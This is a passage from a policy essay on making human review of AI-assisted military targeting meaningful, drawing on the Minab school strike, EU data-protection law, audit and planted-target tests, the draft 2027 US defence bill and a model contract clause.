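A reviewer who saw only the database entry had no way to catch the mistake. According to Semafor, reviewers working from old information had little reason to question the military label unless they compared current satellite photos with earlier ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The table estimates how much other information might have helped, based on what has since come out about the site.

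| What the reviewer could see | Would it have exposed the mistake? |
|---|---|
| The target record with its military label | No, because the label was wrong |
| The date when someone last confirmed the label | Not by itself, but an old date would have been a reason to look further |
| A satellite image from 2018 or later | Probably, if the reviewer noticed the playground markings |
| Images from 2013 and 2018 side by side | Very probably, because the new walls and entrance would stand out |
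| The analyst's remarks from 2019 | Probably, depending on how clearly the analyst described the changes |
| A public map or the school's website | Yes |

These checks could have been done without an informant in Minab or a better AI model. If comparing two images and looking at a public map takes five minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours. That is about two working weeks for Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist, or about a day for the original team of ten. Some targets would have taken much longer to check, and images alone can't show who uses an ordinary office building. The school was one of the easier cases because it had painted walls and a playground.

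The reviewer would also have needed the authority to hold the target back until someone had answered those questions. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders used the records even though analysts had already warned that they were out of date. An analyst who spotted the playground might have got the school removed, because a specific objection is harder to dismiss than a general warning. But even a specific objection might have failed if commanders treated any delay to the list as unacceptable.

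## What would make human review real

European data protection law already deals with decisions that are formally made by a person but largely determined by a machine. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. Even when an exception applies, people can usually demand that a human look at the case.

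Companies are tempted to exploit the word "solely", as armies are with definitions of autonomous weapons. A bank could hire someone to click "approve" and say that the decision was no longer solely automated. The EU's data protection regulators ruled this out in their 2017 guidelines. A company can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

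### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

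The regulation does not cover national security, and it has no force over American or Israeli targeting. But the regulators' test would work almost unchanged for an officer approving strikes. An officer who checks only that a target is male, as some did in Gaza, would fail the test because he does not consider all the relevant data.

The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply because it is about how much influence a score has, and a good tool should have influence. If officers draw strongly on the software's nominations, the ruling's reasoning implies that the software selects the targets, which would make many targeting systems autonomous. An officer who studies every nomination for an hour and agrees with 98% of them also draws strongly on the software, so a rule based on SCHUFA would treat that officer the same as one who approves everything unread.

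The remedies differ too. A rejected borrower can complain, get an explanation and perhaps get the loan. The people in a house on a target list don't know the house is listed, and they can't appeal after the strike. An army therefore has to find out before a strike whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Responsibility without control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and let the agency and the vendor blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

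The experiments on automation bias broadly support Green's first claim, although the West Point cadets did better than he might have expected. His second claim fits the targeting debate well. Officials asked about AI in the Iran war answered that humans approved the strikes, but that gives little information about whether the approvals could have stopped a bad strike.

Green would make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the job and that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the agencies' reasons. An army can't publish its target lists, but it could give Congress the results of tests on its reviewers, in classified form if necessary. If the tests showed that the reviewers could not catch the software's mistakes, the army would have to change how it used the software or stop using it.

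The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the reviewer absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, but much of the blame still fell on the operators.

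An officer who approved the Minab school as a target from a database entry would be in a similar position if the entry was all the officer could see. The commanders who reportedly ignored warnings about old records had more control, as did whoever decided how many targets to hit on the first day. A fair investigation would look beyond the officer and establish what each of these people knew and could have changed.

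### Six ways to test a review

Words like "meaningful" leave a lot of room for argument, so a rule also needs things that inspectors can measure. The table compares six candidates.

| Test | Failure it addresses | How people could game it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per decision | Approvals in seconds | Open the file and do something else | High. At ten minutes each, 20 reviewers can decide on 120 targets an hour |
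| Evidence independent of the machine | Wrong or outdated data behind a nomination | Count two reports from one source as two sources | Minutes if recent images exist, perhaps hours if a drone has to go and look |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Reviewers who see a mistake but approve anyway | Pass the target around until somebody approves it | Low, except for targets that someone refuses |
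| Recorded refusal rates | Units that have stopped refusing anything | Refuse a few targets at random | Almost none |
| Planted false targets | Reviewers who don't notice mistakes | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn the reviewers | About 2% more work if one nomination in 50 is planted |
| Audits after strikes | Mistakes that everyone missed | Audit only the strikes that went well | None before a strike, but a lot of staff time afterwards |

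Review time is the easiest of these to record and probably the worst to turn into a fixed rule. Ten minutes may be too long for a rocket launcher that is about to move and far too short for an apartment block. More time also won't help a reviewer who sees only a false label. Review time is more useful as a warning sign. If a unit's typical review falls from 15 minutes to one during an offensive, somebody should find out why.

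Independent evidence matters more, but people can easily overestimate how much of it they have. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the snipers had already heard about the intercepts, they were probably expecting to see the enemy, so their report added less than it seemed to. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. A machine can therefore be part of the check, provided it doesn't just repeat the data behind the nomination.

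An officer's refusal should stay attached to the target, and only a named superior who has read the reasons should be able to reverse it. If a colleague can approve the same target ten minutes later, the officer's authority to refuse means very little. Commanders can still quietly punish a cautious reviewer with a poor evaluation or a transfer, and no rule will fully prevent that.

### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

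Suppose three units each review 1,000 nominations and refuse 20 of them. All three have a refusal rate of 2%.

| Unit | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Wrong targets among the 980 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1 (0.1%) |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 (18%) |
| C | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 (10%) |

The rate at which reviewers refuse targets can't show whether human review is real or nominal. Three units could each refuse one target in 50. The first has good software and careful reviewers. The second has bad software, and its reviewers catch only the most obvious tenth of the mistakes. The third refuses targets at that rate without looking at them.

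Planted targets supply the missing information. Airports already do something like this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff look at. An army could take a building it knows to be a clinic, give it an outdated military label and see whether reviewers notice. If it also includes targets it knows to be genuine, it can measure both the share of wrong nominations that reviewers refuse (*c*) and the share of right ones they refuse by mistake (*f*). Combined with the overall refusal rate (*r*), these give an estimate of the software's own error rate:

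e = (r − f) / (c − f)

For unit A, *r* is 2%, *c* is 95% and *f* is about 0.1%, so the formula gives the correct error rate of 2%. For unit C, *c* and *f* are both 2%, so the formula divides by zero. It can't produce an estimate because random refusals contain no information about the software. If the real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones, *c* will be too high and the formula will underestimate the software's error rate.

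A planted target must also never reach a weapon. In live operations, that would take a reliable way to withdraw the target as soon as someone approves it, and if that failed, the test could kill the people in the clinic. Exercises are much safer, but reviewers know they are being tested and tend to see more mistakes than they would in a war, which keeps them alert. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

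Audits can find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant as tests. They need a fairly large random sample of strikes, and evidence that the original reviewers did not rely on. If auditors examine 100 strikes and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 390 wrong targets among the 13,000 that US forces struck early in the Iran war. Auditors should also examine some refused nominations, or they won't know how many lawful targets reviewers turned down.

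### The US defence bill for 2027

Congress may put some of this into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. Section 1647 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), deals with autonomous weapons and military AI, which the committee is trying to regulate for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Section 1653 also concerns human oversight of the use of force.

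Most of the language comes from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and much of the rest from one by Senator Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee sent the defense bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

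Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and also AI used in lethal targeting to "support the validation of a target, the decision to engage a target", and some later steps. That should include much of what Maven does. However, the section also copies an exemption from Directive 3000.09 for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and Maven is arguably not a weapon system. Exempting Maven on that basis wouldn't make sense, since it would undo most of the section's provisions on targeting AI, but a Pentagon lawyer could try the argument. Congress could prevent this by deleting the one-line exemption.

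The section doesn't expressly mention target nomination either. Software that only lists candidate targets might fall outside it if a different program validates them. A provision in the House committee's draft was clearer. It would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But guidelines are less binding than a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight.

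Kelly's phrase is less strict than it sounds. The Senate bill defines ultimate human responsibility as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". This includes the ability to supervise or stop an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore leave out the means to stop an attack and argue that including it didn't suit the system. Like the directive, the definition requires only ability, so an officer who could have studied the evidence but didn't would satisfy it.

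The bill also prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it defines those levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. Both levels describe risk rather than judgment, and the definition doesn't specify what a person has to do at either one. For AI that isn't a weapon, level 2 depends on whether the system uses certain private data or whether its failure would severely affect its mission, with no mention of civilian deaths.

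The more useful parts for testing a review are less prominent:

- The Pentagon would have to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" so that investigators can examine an attack afterwards.
- It would have to collect reports of cases in which AI selected a target that broke the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. That would include mistakes that reviewers caught.
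- Operators could report concerns about a system's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This protects someone who says that the software is bad, but doesn't clearly protect someone who refuses a particular target.
- Under section 1650, vendors' AI tools would have to cite the sources behind the text and images they produce, which would help an officer see that two reports came from the same informant.
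- Section 1649 would order research on how AI affects soldiers' skills, including overreliance, and allows controlled experiments. It could produce the tests on serving officers that nobody has published so far.

Section 1647 requires the records and controls only "to the maximum extent practicable". It sets no minimum review time and does not require independent evidence or tests with planted targets. Kelly's original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also lacked these requirements, but it would have required the Pentagon to publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together.

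The committee also softened the Coons–Reed text. It changed "continuous and rigorous human oversight" in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to "appropriate human oversight". It added that the section should not prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, and that the section is "temporary in nature", lasting until the technology needs less direct oversight. The first addition could matter a great deal, because hurried review does the most harm in war.

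Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from dropping the human-judgment standard just by rewriting its own policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override President Trump's order to update the directive, by keeping humans in the kill chain. That claim is too strong, because the bill, like the directive, allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The bill would also make the review of new weapons easier to pass. The directive requires approval from three senior officials, whereas the bill requires it from one under secretary or a designee, who only has to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

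Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, thinks Congress is worried about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". This worry is reasonable, but a law meant to address it could ensure that someone can always be held responsible without ensuring that this person has the time and evidence to decide. By Elish's argument, that person would be a "crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision they had little control over.

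None of this is law yet. The House had passed its own bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on AI. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have agreed on a final text, and negotiators could still change or drop section 1647.

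Members of Congress have also introduced separate bills. One from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would require "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for intentionally lethal strikes, according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that missile defence would be exempt. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would protect whistleblowers and require detailed records of how targets were selected, according to *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* (Gizmodo). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would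 exclude semi-autonomous systems, Responsible Statecraft reports, so it would probably not cover most targeting software.

### A model clause

A company could put a test of human review into its own usage policy or contract without waiting for Congress or for the UN talks, which will not report until 2028. The clause below applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, and it doesn't use definitions that the customer can rewrite.

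> The customer may not attack a person, building or other object that the model helped to nominate, rank or describe as a target unless it meets four conditions. First, before the attack, a qualified reviewer has examined evidence showing what the target is and how people are using it now, and none of that evidence came from the model or the records the model used. Second, the reviewer can refuse or postpone the attack without penalty, and only a named superior who has read the reviewer's reasons may reverse a refusal and must record why. Third, in the past 90 days, randomly chosen reviewers from the unit have taken a test of 200 nominations, at the pace and with the information they have in operations, and have refused at least 32 of the 40 false ones and approved at least 144 of the 160 genuine ones. Fourth, the customer records what each reviewer examined, for how long, and what the reviewer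 decided, while auditors from outside the chain of command write the tests, check a random sample of approvals and refusals, and tell the company whether each unit meets these conditions. A unit that fails the test may not use the model for targeting until it has slowed down or given its reviewers better evidence, and has passed. This clause does not apply to defence against incoming missiles, shells or drones.

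The test needs two pass marks because a unit could meet the first by refusing every target. Forty false targets are enough to identify bad units but not to rank good ones. A unit that catches half of all mistakes on average would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts, while one that catches 70% would pass about one time in nine. The exact marks are a policy choice. If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 2% of approved targets will be wrong, which may be tolerable for isolated gun positions but not for family homes.

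Here is how the clause would treat several reviewers:

| Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|
| Has 20 seconds and sees an address, the software's summary and a score | Forbidden, because there is no independent evidence. The unit would probably fail the test as well |
| Has two hours, but sees only the database record that the software used | Forbidden, for the same lack of evidence |
| Has two hours, recent images from another source and the power to refuse | Allowed if the unit has passed the test |
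| Has 20 seconds and watches live drone video of a tank that the software found in a satellite image | Allowed if the unit has passed the test at that pace |
| Commander who signs in 20 seconds after an analyst's two-hour review | Allowed if the analyst's review meets the conditions and is still current |

The clause sets no minimum time because the test shows whether reviewers have enough. People who can reliably recognise tanks in 20 seconds don't need two hours, but if they can't tell a depot from a school in 20 seconds, they fail and the unit has to give them longer. At Minab, the first condition would have required someone to look for current evidence of how the building was being used.

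The test takes slow reviewers a lot of time. At two hours per nomination, 200 nominations take 400 hours, or two and a half working days for a team of 20. At 20 seconds each, they take little more than an hour in total. An army might resent a rule that burdens its most careful units the most, and auditors could reasonably let a unit with a good record take the test less often.

The Pentagon would probably object that the clause lets a company interfere in operations. The clause doesn't give the company an off switch or a say in any particular strike, so it should be compatible with June's presidential memorandum. Auditors with security clearances would tell the company only whether each unit had met the conditions. But the clause does set rules for how commanders run their reviews. Congress could meet that objection by putting the same four conditions in a statute.

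Neither version would limit how many civilians a commander may knowingly accept killing.
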